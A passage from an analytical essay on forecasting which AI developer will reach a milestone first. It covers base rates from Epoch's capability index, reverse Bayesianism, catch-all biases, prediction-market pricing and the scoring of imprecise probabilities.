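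Counting each unbroken period in the lead as one observation partly solves the problem, since OpenAI's four consecutive records would then count once. Ignoring small gains is another partial remedy. Counting each day in the lead as a separate observation would make the problem much worse.

| What counts as one observation | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Laplace | Good–Turing | Walley's model, *s* = 2 |
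|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day in the lead | 1,020, 208, 39 | 0.08% | 0% | 0–0.16% |
| Record | 13, 3, 2 | 5% | 0% | 0–10% |
| Record by at least one point | 11, 1, 2 | 6% | 7% | 0–12.5% |
| Unbroken spell in the lead | 5, 3, 2 | 8% | 0% | 0–17% |

Every row covers the same three and a half years. Counting days makes the estimate look far too precise, because the leader rarely changes from one day to the next. Counting spells is the most defensible of the four options, but it still overstates the evidence because five of the ten spells belong to one company.

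The third row shows how sensitive the Good–Turing estimate is to the counting rule when the sample is small. If a model has to beat the last counted record by a full point, Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5 drop out and Anthropic has one record left. The estimate then rises from zero to 7%, even though nothing about outsiders has changed. Starting the count a few weeks earlier has a similar effect. Meta's LLaMA-65B, from February 2023, would then hold the first record, but only because the index leaves out everything released before 2023. Meta would count as a one-time leader, and the estimate would be 1/19, or 5%.

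Even the list of past record holders can change. Epoch fits all the scores together, so adding new models and benchmarks can change older models' scores. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Epoch ranked Fable 5 one point above GPT-5.5 Pro. In Epoch's analysis of how long models stay on top, which uses data through that month, Fable 5 is 0.3 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, and in the September table it is 0.8 points above. Epoch ranks models by their central estimates and counts any new high score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

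Another index would give a different history of which developer led. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes Claude Fable 5.2 overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November 2026. Google hadn't led since December 2025 by Epoch's count, which runs to September 2026.

The developer that sets the next ECI record may also not be the first to reach the milestone. The ECI measures general capability, and Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. An outsider could therefore be first to a milestone in mathematics or cybersecurity without coming near the ECI record. Past records also depended on the methods in use at the time. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September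 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. OpenAI already held many records when it introduced reasoning models, but the developer of the next new method might hold few or none.

The chance of an unlisted winner also depends on how far away the milestone is. Under Laplace's rule, each future record has the same 5% chance of going to a new leader, but the chance that at least one of the next *m* records does is *m* / (*m* + 19). This reaches 50% after nineteen records, or about three and a half years at the recent pace. Once a new company has taken the lead, it's a serious contender for later milestones, so a forecaster shouldn't apply today's 5% to a milestone she expects in 2035.

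For a milestone that closely resembles the index and is likely to arrive soon, the spells give some support for an upper bound of around 17% on the chance that a developer that has never led will reach it first. If the question lists xAI, Meta and Moonshot by name, some of that 17% belongs to them rather than to Other. The figure is also of little use for estimating the chance of an actor nobody had thought of, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all well-known AI developers before they first took the lead.

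### When a new actor gets a name

Sooner or later, the forecaster will hear of a company that should be listed separately. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this case, because it only moves probability among answers she already has. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, suggest that someone who becomes aware of new possibilities should keep the relative likelihoods of the old ones. Wenmackers and Romeijn have a similar rule for scientific theories, which splits the old catch-all into the new theory and a smaller catch-all and keeps the ratios among the theories already on the list.

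Suppose the forecaster discovers a start-up, D, and gives it a 4% chance. She can take all of that from Other's 10%, which leaves listed labs A, B and C at 40%, 30% and 20%, still in the ratio 4:3:2.

But suppose she looks at D's results and gives it a 20% chance. D was always part of Other, so her earlier 10% for Other must have been too low. She can still keep the ratios among A, B and C by reducing every figure on the old list by a fifth. This changes the ratio between A and the original Other, which now consists of D and the remaining outsiders. If she had kept every old ratio, including those with Other, D could never have had more than 10%. A forecaster who sets Other too low and follows the rule strictly will therefore underrate every newcomer.

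| Answer | Before | D gets 4% | D gets 20%, ratios kept | D gets 20%, mostly from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| D | – | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Remaining outsiders | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The rule doesn't determine whether she should give D 4% or 20%, because many revised forecasts preserve the same ratios. *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism* (2020) identifies this as a key limitation and proposes an additional assumption that narrows the choice. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to discoveries that rule out an old possibility. For example, if D has bought all the chips lab C needed, C's probability can fall to zero.

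A more serious objection is that the ratios sometimes *should* change. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson give the example of someone who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. He suspects an affair. Then another friend suggests that the two might be planning his surprise birthday party, which hadn't occurred to him. The new possibility explains the evidence that made him suspicious, so an affair should now seem less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, though both were on his original list.

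In the invented race, the equivalent is a start-up, D, whose founders have just left lab A. If they took A's best ideas with them, A's chances should fall more than B's. In the table's last column, A falls behind B. A defender of reverse Bayesianism could say that the forecaster should first add D while keeping the old ratios, then use Bayes' rule to account for where D's founders came from. That works if she learns the facts in that order and can say how likely they were under each answer. It is less convincing for the surprise party, where the man thought of a new explanation without learning any new fact.

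Anna Mahtani objects that the forecaster may be unable to keep all the ratios. In one example, a guest in a flat hears someone singing in the shower. He believes only the landlord and one tenant, Bob, live there, so he considers "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" equally likely. Then he realises there might be a second tenant. If he keeps the ratio of "Bob" to "the landlord", the ratio of "a tenant" to "the landlord" has to rise, and if he keeps the second ratio, the first has to fall.

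Forecasts by lab and by country can conflict in the same way. Suppose a forecaster considers only two candidates and gives the American lab A 2/3 and the Chinese lab C 1/3. An American start-up then appears, and she gives it 10%. If she keeps the ratio between A and C, they fall to 60% and 30%, and the chance of an American winner rises to 70%. If she keeps the ratio between an American and a Chinese winner, China stays at 33% and A falls to 57%. The advice to keep the old ratios is therefore incomplete, because the right ratio to keep depends on whether her evidence was about the labs or the countries. She should probably keep the ratio between the labs if she had compared their test results, but keeping the ratio between the countries is better justified if she had compared their chip supplies.

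Thinking Machines is a real example of a start-up with founders from a leading lab. A forecaster who held strictly to the old ratios when it appeared would have ignored the possibility that Murati's departure had weakened OpenAI. There is little sign of that in the ECI records so far, since OpenAI set eight of the eleven between February 2025 and September 2026. Thinking Machines' latest release, Inkling 2 Mini, scores 20 on the index run by Artificial Analysis (2026), while PYMNTS gives the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, a score of 65. Inkling 2 Mini is a small model designed for efficiency, so the comparison doesn't show what the company could do with a larger one. For now, it seems reasonable to take a small share for Thinking Machines from Other and leave the ratio between OpenAI and its main rivals unchanged.

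The same reasoning would have been wrong about an earlier group that left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's models have since taken the ECI record from OpenAI's three times.

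## How lists of actors shape forecasts and market prices

When people answer a question about an AI race, a website or an organiser has usually decided which labs to name and which to leave in "Other". Psychologists have found since the 1970s that such decisions change the probabilities people give. None of the experiments described here asked about AI developers, but many used a similar task, in which people divided 100% among several named answers and a catch-all.

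### Removing causes from a list

In the best-known experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, *Fault Trees*) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, and asked how many of every 100 failures each branch would cause. The full diagram had six named branches and one for "all other problems". Two other groups saw diagrams with three of the named branches missing, so failures from those causes belonged under "all other problems".

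| Branch | Full list | Starting system, ignition and vandalism removed | Battery, fuel and other engine problems removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Vandalism | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
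| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The last row is the original 7.8% plus the shares that people who saw the full list gave to the removed branches. "All other problems" rose in both shortened lists, but by only 16% of the removed branches' share in one and 28% in the other. Most of the rest went to the branches that were still visible. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

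Suppose a forecaster of the invented race would give A, B, C and Other probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. If the organiser leaves B off the list, Other should rise to 0.40, because it now includes B. If the forecaster behaved like the people in the car experiment, Other would rise only to between 0.15 and 0.18, and A would rise from 0.40 to about 0.55, though she had learned nothing about A.

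*Fault Trees* also reports that people judged a branch more important when it appeared as two separate branches. Adding detail to the whole diagram, or to some of its branches, had only small effects.

Later researchers disagreed about why people neglect branches missing from a fault tree. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. They varied how credible the cover story was and separately observed which causes people could think of.

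- *Availability*: people don't think of causes they can't see.
- *Ambiguity*: people count a missing cause under one of the remaining branches. Edward Hirt and John Castellan had argued for this in 1988. Someone who sees no ignition branch might reasonably treat an ignition fault as an engine problem.
- *Credibility*: people assume that whoever drew the diagram included all the important causes.

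Ambiguity is probably a smaller problem for lists of AI labs, because lab names are more distinct than parts of a car, although someone who doesn't see Microsoft on a list might count its chances under OpenAI. Credibility is harder to dismiss, because organisers usually name the strongest candidates, and a forecaster who knows little about AI can learn something from the list. But she would be wrong to trust a list that its organiser hasn't updated in two years.

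### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation. In their theory, people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, *s*, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of one description against another is:

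P(X rather than Y) = s(X) / (s(X) + s(Y))

Replacing a general description with a list of its parts is called *unpacking*, and support theory predicts that it usually increases support. In one study, students estimated the probability that a death in the United States was due to natural causes. One group gave "natural causes" 58%. Another gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, a total of 73% for the same event.

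The theory also predicts what happens when a site asks a separate yes-or-no question about each lab. Suppose a forecaster's support for A, B, C and Other is 4, 3, 2 and 1 when she considers each by name. A question about A alone combines the other three as "someone else". Their support should be 6, but suppose it falls to 5 because she doesn't think of them individually. Her probability for A is then 4/9, or 44%, instead of 40%. If combining the alternatives lowers their support by one unit in every question, she gives B 33%, C 22% and Other 11%.

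These probabilities add up to 111%, even though her answers to each question are consistent (she gives A 44% and "someone else" 56%, for example). A bookmaker could exploit the total. Separate forecasts can also add up to more than 100% because their answers overlap, as with the 113% for different types of research group on Metaculus, so readers can't tell the cause from a high total alone.

According to Tversky and Koehler, the excess grows when the evidence is compatible with several answers. If a forecaster reads that A, B and C have all made excellent progress, she might raise her probability for each of them in three separate questions. Those probabilities can all rise only if the probability of Other falls by the same total, and it was just 10% to begin with.

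Unpacking a category can also lower the probability people give it if the listed examples are unusual, as Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004. People gave "disease" a lower probability as a cause of death when the description mentioned a few uncommon diseases and then "any other disease". An organiser may therefore lower the probability of Other by describing it as "anyone else, such as a small university or a hobbyist", and could raise it by writing "anyone else, such as Nvidia or the US government".

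### Judgements drawn towards equal shares

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found a related bias in five studies published in 2005. People gave the listed answers probabilities that were too close to equal, as if they had started with equal shares and adjusted too little for what they knew. Fox and Clemen called this *partition dependence* because the result depends on how someone divides the possibilities. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

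To see how this could affect the invented race, suppose a forecaster's answers are a weighted average of what she believes (70%) and an equal split among the listed actors (30%). These weights are only for illustration.

| Answer | What she believes | Four answers on the list | Other split into five entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.355 | 0.318 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.285 | 0.248 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.215 | 0.178 |
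| Other, in total | 0.10 | 0.145 | 0.258 |

The probability of "Other" is too *high* in both lists. The bias toward equal shares raises probabilities that should be below an equal share and lowers those that should be above it, so it makes people underrate a catch-all only when the catch-all covers a large part of the field.

A bias towards equal shares also can't fully explain the car experiment. Each shortened diagram had four branches, so an equal share was 25%. People who started at 25% and moved too little towards 46.8% or 61.1% would have ended above 25%, but their answers were 14.0% and 22.7%. They must have neglected the missing causes as well. Conversely, Fox and Clemen argued that availability, ambiguity and people's guesses about what the experimenter wants can't fully explain partition dependence.

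The bias also appears in market prices, even though a trader who noticed it could profit from it. In work published in 2013, Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer, Fox and Thomas Langer created markets that divided the same possible outcomes into different sets of contracts, first in a two-hour laboratory session and then over several weeks of basketball and World Cup football. In both settings, splitting a range of outcomes into separate contracts raised the range's total price. Prices from existing markets on economic statistics and horse races showed a similar pattern.

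The evidence from existing markets is weaker than the experimental evidence, because nobody assigned the markets' contracts at random. Sonnemann and colleagues acknowledged that some other theory might explain any one of their four sets of results, but argued that none explained all four. The controlled experiments seem more relevant to AI markets. A trader who sees only one list of labs has no price from a different list for comparison, so she may not notice that the list has influenced her.

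### A contest that an unlisted company won

Good Judgment Open's question about the 2025 ARC Prize named six companies and offered a catch-all, "Another organization". The crowd gave the catch-all a 28% probability, and it turned out to be the correct answer. ARC Prize (2025) reports that the team NVARC came first with 24.03% on the private puzzles, ahead of 16.53% for second place. The team's two members, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, were researchers at NVIDIA, so the winner was a well-known company that the question had not listed by name.

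The crowd did better than equal shares would have (a Brier score of 0.65 against 0.86), but the contest rules could have helped it do better still. ARC Prize gave entrants no internet access, which excluded systems that run on their makers' servers, such as GPT, o3 and Claude. The six listed companies could have entered smaller models that ran offline, but not their best-known products. The field of outsiders was also large, since *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) counts 1,455 teams. A forecaster who put 90% on "Another organization" and divided the rest equally would have scored 0.01.

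The question's wording may have misled forecasters. The question was about performance "in the 2025 ARC Prize", but it also directed them to a public leaderboard, and ARC Prize runs one that includes commercial systems. When ARC Prize announced the winners in December, the best commercial model it had verified was Anthropic's Opus 4.5, at 37.6%. Another company, Poetiq, had scored 54% with a system that added software to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Forecasters who thought those results would count had good reason to favor the famous labs.

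This result is weak evidence that crowds underrate catch-all options. An event with a true chance of 28% happens more than a quarter of the time, and the result would be only two and a half times as likely if the true chance were 70%. The crowd also gave "Another organization" twice an equal share, so it hadn't ignored that option. Only 23 people took part, compared with an average of 136 on the site's questions in their first six months. The case is also memorable because the catch-all won, so it is little guide to how often catch-alls win in general.

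### A market with no catch-all

The exchange Kalshi lists contracts on which company will have the top coding model at the end of 2026, according to LiveBench, a public benchmark. No contract covers "Other". Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* defines the company in each contract as "a specified AI research organization", and the contract pays $1 if that company has the highest Coding Average at 10 a.m. Eastern time on the chosen date. If several companies tie, they share the dollar, rounded down to a whole cent. Later corrections to the leaderboard don't count. Kalshi can list more contracts at its discretion. The US regulator's record, CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2025), dates the original certification to 14 March 2025.

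商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (27 August 2026), a Taiwanese press report, noted that all nine Kalshi contracts would be worth nothing if an unlisted company won. This was a realistic possibility. Abacus.AI had no Kalshi contract, but its model Smaug-Agentic was in fifth place with 82.47 points, and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had 85.99.

Abacus.AI made Smaug-Agentic by further training Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kalshi's terms don't specify who "has" a model that one company built on another's. If Smaug-Agentic reached the top, someone would have to decide whether Abacus.AI or Moonshot had won.

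商傳媒 (Sun Media) also gives forecasts from a panel of eight, whose median probabilities were 36.7% for OpenAI, 35.0% for Anthropic and 9.5% for a company without a contract. The panel thought a new open-weight model in the last quarter of the year could raise the 9.5%. It isn't clear whether the panel was human. The article describes its "AI jury" as a group of specialists from different fields but names none of them, and the original source could have meant eight AI models. The 9.5% therefore illustrates the arithmetic but is weak evidence about LiveBench.

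Setting aside fees and ties, the fair prices of the nine tickets should add up to the probability that one of the nine companies wins:

total of the listed prices = $1 × (1 − P(an unlisted company wins))

With the panel's figure, the total should be about 90.5 cents. The missing catch-all explains only a small part of the market's disagreement with the panel. Bids for Anthropic were close to 60 cents when the panel gave it 35.0%. If the traders had all assumed that a listed company would win, the panel's equivalent figure would be 0.350 / 0.905, or 38.7%, which is less than four points closer to the bids.

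If the ticket prices for all the listed actors add up to more than $1, traders can easily correct the total by selling one ticket of each kind. They can't easily correct a total that is too low, because any shortfall might be the correct price for the chance that an unlisted actor reaches the milestone first.

Three pages show prices for this contract or its predecessor. Robinhood's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* covers the predecessor, for 1 January 2026. Solflare's page of the same title and Octagon AI, a site that compares market prices with its own model's forecasts, cover the contract for the end of 2026.

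| Page | Prices shown, in cents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | OpenAI 73, Anthropic 30, Google 6 | 109 |
| Octagon AI | Anthropic 49, OpenAI 28, Google 11, xAI 9, DeepSeek 4 | 101 |
| Solflare | Anthropic 62, OpenAI 31, Google 6 | 99 |

Read as probabilities, these totals leave 1% or less for all unlisted companies and the other listed companies combined. Traders may have neglected outsiders, as people neglected the missing causes in the car experiment. But the totals can't prove this, because a displayed price may be one at which nobody could sell.

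Suppose someone trusted the panel and could sell all nine tickets for a total of 99 cents. She would keep the 99 cents if an outsider won and lose 1 cent otherwise, so her expected profit would be 99 − 90.5 = 8.5 cents. A one-cent fee on each ticket would cost her 9 cents and turn that profit into a loss, so an error of this size can persist even if everyone knows about it.

### What happens to bets on Other when the list grows

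A catch-all entry can cause a practical problem if the organiser later wants to list one of its actors separately. Suppose a trader buys 100 tickets on Other at 10 cents each. The site then gives a start-up, D, its own entry, and traders price D at 4 cents and the remaining Other at 6 cents.

Manifold's documentation describes a rule that would protect this trader. When someone adds an answer to a market with an Other option, anyone who holds shares in Other keeps them and gets the same number of shares in the new answer. She would have 100 shares in D, worth $4, and 100 in the smaller Other, worth $6, so her bet would still cover every actor it covered when she bought it.

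An individual organiser can also decide when to stop adding names. The creator of Manifold's market on who would lead the AGI race at the end of 2025 promised to be generous with new options until the end of 2024 and to add none after that. A company not listed by then would have stayed in the "Other" option, however prominent it became. At one point "Other" was at 9%, ahead of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

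Polymarket uses a different method, called "augmented negative risk", for some of its markets. These markets start with unnamed placeholders and an explicit Other, and the exchange can later assign a placeholder to a new candidate. If the winner isn't named on the list when the market closes, Other wins. But once a new candidate is named, Other no longer covers it, and people who hold Other don't receive tickets on that candidate. Polymarket's developer documentation warns that the meaning of Other changes in this way and advises against trading it directly.

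In the example, the trader's 100 tickets would fall in value from $10 to $6 when D was listed by name, even if nobody's opinion of D had changed. A careful trader would allow for this in advance. If she thought outsiders had a 10% chance, but that half of it belonged to companies Polymarket would name before they won, she should pay only 5 cents for Other. A reader who took the 5 cents as the probability that a currently unlisted actor would win would get half the trader's actual estimate.

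Sites such as Metaculus, where people submit probabilities instead of buying shares, have to decide how to score forecasts made before D was listed separately. Treating D's probability as zero would be unfair to a forecaster who had put 10% on Other, since her forecast covered D. Crediting her with 10% if either D or the remaining Other wins would preserve her original log score of −2.30.

However, that arrangement can only be temporary. Someone who updates her forecast has to divide the 10% between D and Other, perhaps as 4% and 6%, while someone who does nothing gets credit for the full 10% on both. The second person's probabilities in effect add up to 110%. A site that wants sincere forecasts therefore needs a short deadline for updating, after which old forecasts either expire or are explicitly divided.

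### Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices

Even with a complete list, a market price is only roughly a probability. Fees are the simplest reason. If a trader thinks lab A has a 40% chance and pays a fee of 2 cents per ticket, she will buy only below 38 cents and sell only above 42. At 41 cents she won't trade, even though she thinks the price is too high.

A site may also show a price at which nobody can trade. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 65.5% chance of a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, but buying "Yes" cost 68.3 cents and buying "No" cost 37.3 cents. Buying both would have cost $1.056 for a guaranteed $1. Buying No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7 cents, and the displayed 65.5% is the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3.

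The total depends heavily on which prices are added up. For the seven valuation ranges in that market, buying Yes on all of them cost $1.115, selling Yes on all of them brought in $0.871, and the midpoints added up to $0.993. The market therefore looks badly inconsistent if buying prices are used, but the midpoints show almost no inconsistency. Such differences are especially likely in small markets, and only about $319,000 had been traded in this one.

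Walley defined lower and upper probabilities as the prices at which one person would buy and sell. A market's two prices usually come from different people, so 62.7% and 68.3% can't be assumed to be lower and upper probabilities in this sense. Suppose one trader would buy A's ticket at 30 cents and sell at 50, and another would buy at 40 and sell at 55. The highest offer to buy is 40 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 50, so the market's range is 40 to 50, which is narrower than either trader's range. Adding more traders can narrow this range but not widen it, even if every one of them is very unsure, so the gap between a market's buying and selling prices is a poor measure of ignorance.

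### Money tied up for years

A contract on the first AGI might not pay for many years, and traders could earn interest elsewhere in the meantime. Suppose A has a 40% chance, the contract settles in five years, and a safe investment pays 4% a year, so that a dollar would grow to about $1.22 by then. A trader who cares only about her expected return will buy A's ticket only if it costs less than 0.40 / 1.22, or 33 cents. She will bet against A only if that costs less than 0.60 / 1.22, or 49 cents, so A's price must be above 51 cents.

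Any price between 33 and 51 cents can therefore persist even if every trader agrees that the chance is 40%. The range would be narrower if the exchange paid interest on money in open bets. The lost interest has a negligible effect on the price of a contract that settles in a month.

Delay also allows *overpriced long shots* to persist. These are tickets on unlikely winners that cost more than they are worth. Suppose an obscure start-up has a 1% chance of winning, but enthusiasts have pushed its ticket up to 5 cents. Betting against it costs 95 cents and returns 99 cents on average, a gain of about 4% over five years. The safe investment gains 22% over the same period, so traders have little reason to correct the price.

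Long shots are often overpriced at racetracks, where economists first documented the pattern, but recent results from prediction markets are mixed. *Betting on the Ballot* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis of Kalshi's odds on the day before 645 American primary elections. In races the analysis classed as competitive, underdogs won roughly 30% more often than the odds implied. At that rate, a candidate priced at 20 cents would win about 26% of the time, so contracts on these underdogs were underpriced. The analysis came from a campaigning group, the Campaign for Accountability, and covered only primaries.

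Another analysis found that prices were fairly accurate. According to EconoTimes' *Study of Limitless Contracts Finds Prices Matched Outcomes* (2026), the firm Tiger Research sorted 2,681 contracts on the exchange Limitless into ten bands by price. In nine of them, the share that paid out was within four percentage points of the quoted odds. But about 85% of the contracts were on sport, and a four-point error is much more serious for an outsider at 3% than for a favourite at 60%.

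Both analyses used prices from a day before the result, when the wait for a payout hardly matters, so they can't show whether traders overprice long shots in a five-year contract on an AI milestone. For a catch-all option, the biases could work in opposite directions, because traders may overpay for small chances but also neglect actors who aren't listed.

### Prices on leaderboards

Most of the money in markets about AI leadership is bet on leaderboards, because those bets settle quickly and clearly. Lance's *Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões* (2026) gives Kalshi's figures on 14 August 2026 for which company will have the best AI at the end of the year: Anthropic 66.2%, OpenAI 14.5% and xAI 9.4%. The contract settles according to LM Arena, a site where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer.

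In another market two months later, Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of October, as *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported on 13 October. Anthropic had 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI less than 1%. Meta's chance had more than doubled from about 1.5% after the company released new models.

These prices don't necessarily contradict each other, since they concern different dates. But leaderboard prices are weak evidence about who will reach AGI first, because a company can be almost certain not to lead a leaderboard in two weeks and still be a strong contender for a milestone several years away. OpenAI had less than 1% in the October market and 14.5% in the August one, and the panel gave it 36.7% for LiveBench. In June, Metaculus forecasters had given it a 21.6% chance of reaching AGI first.

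To use a leaderboard price in a forecast about a milestone, one needs two more estimates. Suppose lab A has a 70% chance of topping the leaderboard at the end of the month. The forecaster thinks A would have a 50% chance of reaching the milestone first if it does, and a 20% chance if it doesn't:

0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.41

Only the 70% comes from the market. If leading this month made no difference to A's long-term chances, the 50% and the 20% would be the same number, and the leaderboard price would not affect the result.

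## Whether ranges can be scored and sincerely reported

Ranges are much harder to score than single probabilities. Traders who misjudge lab A's chances lose money, but a forecaster who publishes a range of 0.30 to 0.50 for A risks nothing unless someone can score it afterwards.

Part of the difficulty is that people expect three things from an "honest" forecast. A report is *sincere* if it states what the forecaster thinks, whatever the reward. Its bounds are *honest* if they are no tighter than her evidence supports. If the evidence supports 0.30 to 0.50 for A, for example, honest bounds must include that whole range. The report is *useful* if it includes enough of what she knows to help someone make a decision.

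| What she thinks | What she reports | Sincere? | No tighter than her evidence? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30–0.50 | 0.30–0.50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.30–0.50 | 0–1, to avoid blame | No | Yes | No |
| 0.39–0.41, from overconfidence | 0.39–0.41 | Yes | No | Misleading |
| 0–1, because she hasn't looked at the evidence | 0–1 | Yes | Yes | No |

A vacuous range of "0 to 1" can be sincere and fully justified but still useless. A reader also can't tell from it whether the forecaster knows nothing or is protecting her reputation.

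### Why one race can't test a range

Lab A will either be first or not, and both outcomes are compatible with a probability of 0.30 to 0.50. Only a probability of exactly 0 or 1 could be proved wrong. A range for the *year* of the milestone could be checked against the true year, but a range of probabilities can't be checked against the outcome in the same way, because the outcome counts as 1 or 0 and neither is between 0.30 and 0.50. The natural comparison would be with the share of races that A wins, but there will be only one race.

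A single forecast of 0.40 has the same problem, but a proper scoring rule gives the forecaster a reason to report it sincerely. The obvious way to extend this to ranges is to turn each range into one number and score that. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013), which concerns a medical expert system, converted imprecise probabilities into precise ones to apply the Brier score.

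The table compares three simple ways of applying the Brier score to the question of whether A wins. Each cell gives the penalty if A wins, then the penalty if A doesn't.

| Report for A | Score the midpoint | Average the scores of both ends | Score only the better end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.36, 0.16 | 0.36, 0.16 | 0.36, 0.16 |
| 0.30–0.50 | 0.36, 0.16 | 0.37, 0.17 | 0.25, 0.09 |
| 0.10–0.70 | 0.36, 0.16 | 0.45, 0.25 | 0.09, 0.01 |
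| 0–1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 |

Scoring the midpoint gives 0.30–0.50 and 0.10–0.70 the same score, so the forecaster has no incentive to report the range she believes. Averaging the scores of both ends in effect penalises width. Whoever wins, she scores better by reporting 0.40 than by reporting either range, which rewards her for hiding her ignorance. An explicit bonus for narrow ranges would do the same. Scoring only the better end instead rewards wide ranges, because a report of "0 to 1" always gets a perfect score.

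### The impossibility result

A cleverer formula won't solve this. A proper scoring rule is *strictly* proper if every insincere report has a worse expected score than the sincere one. The Brier and log scores are strictly proper for single probabilities, but Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no score with a few reasonable properties is strictly proper for ranges. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of the result and explain its assumptions:

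- *Extensionality*: the score depends only on the report and the outcome.
- *Quantifiability*: the score is a single number.
- *Continuity*: a very small change in the report makes only a small difference to the score.
- *Admissibility*: if one report does at least as well as another whatever happens, anyone who finds the other acceptable must find this one acceptable too.
- *Strict immodesty*: a rational person finds only her own opinion acceptable.

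These assumptions conflict if rational people can have ranges as well as single probabilities. One way to see why is to follow a range as it changes gradually around a loop. The range for A starts at 0.30–0.50. Its upper end rises to 0.70, then its lower end rises to 0.50. The upper end then falls to 0.50, and the lower end falls to 0.30. The loop doesn't pass through any range twice before returning to the start.

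The penalty a range would get if A won changes continuously around the loop. Two routes lead from the range with the highest such penalty to the range with the lowest, and by continuity every value in between occurs on both. Two different ranges must therefore have the same penalty if A wins. If A doesn't win, one of them, R, does at least as well as the other, S. R then does at least as well as S whoever wins, so a forecaster who believes S must find R acceptable too, which strict immodesty forbids.

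Single probabilities avoid this problem because they lie on a line. Raising A's probability from 0.30 to 0.50 reduces the penalty if A wins and increases it if A doesn't, and the forecaster can return to 0.30 only by reversing that change.

Anyone who accepts the proof has to give up at least one assumption. The philosopher Jim Joyce, who defends ranges, would give up quantifiability. A tournament could then score every probability in a range and publish all the scores. If A won, the penalties would run from 0.25 to 0.49 for a report of 0.30–0.50, and from 0.09 to 0.81 for 0.10–0.70. The wider range includes both the lowest and the highest penalty, so the tournament would still need another rule to decide who gets the prize.

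Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would give up strict immodesty instead. If one person thinks the chance of rain is 0.90 and another, with the same data, thinks it is 0.901, it seems excessive to require each to consider the other irrational. Ranges have the same problem, since someone at 0.85–0.95 would have to reject 0.8499–0.95. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler require only that a rational person not find her own opinion unacceptable. This is a reasonable principle about belief but too weak for paying forecasters, because a score that gave everyone the same result would meet it while giving nobody a reason to report sincerely.

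Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler mention that, in conversation, Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb instead took the result as another reason to reject ranges.

### Whether accuracy can favour a range

Pettigrew and Leitgeb are among the philosophers who score opinions by their closeness to the truth and try to derive all the rules of rational belief from the aim of accuracy. A range is hard to justify on this approach. The Brier score penalizes a forecast of 0.40 by 0.36 if A wins and 0.16 if A doesn't. If a range had penalties of 0.35 and 0.15, it would be more accurate in both outcomes, so nobody should ever believe 0.40, even after seeing A win 40% of a thousand similar races. If its penalties were 0.37 and 0.17, nobody should believe the range. If they were equal to those for 0.40, accuracy would give no reason to prefer either. If the range did better than 0.40 in one outcome and worse in the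 other, the same problem would arise with a different single probability.

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, concludes that, given some plausible constraints on how to measure accuracy, people who base rationality on accuracy must reject the view that thin evidence *requires* a range. She argues that even allowing ranges is a problem for them. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, however, finds that some measures of accuracy do recommend ranges, but only when paired with particular decision rules.

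According to Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, the standard approach also has the odd consequence that someone may switch back and forth between a range and a single probability without any new evidence. They propose an alternative on which moving arbitrarily from a range to a single number can be rational, but moving the other way never is. A forecaster at 0.30–0.50 could then settle on 0.40 when she has to bet, but someone who started at 0.40 couldn't widen it to 0.30–0.50 just to look modest.

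These arguments matter less to an official who only reads forecasts, because a range can be informative even if it is no more accurate than its midpoint.

### Paying forecasters through decisions

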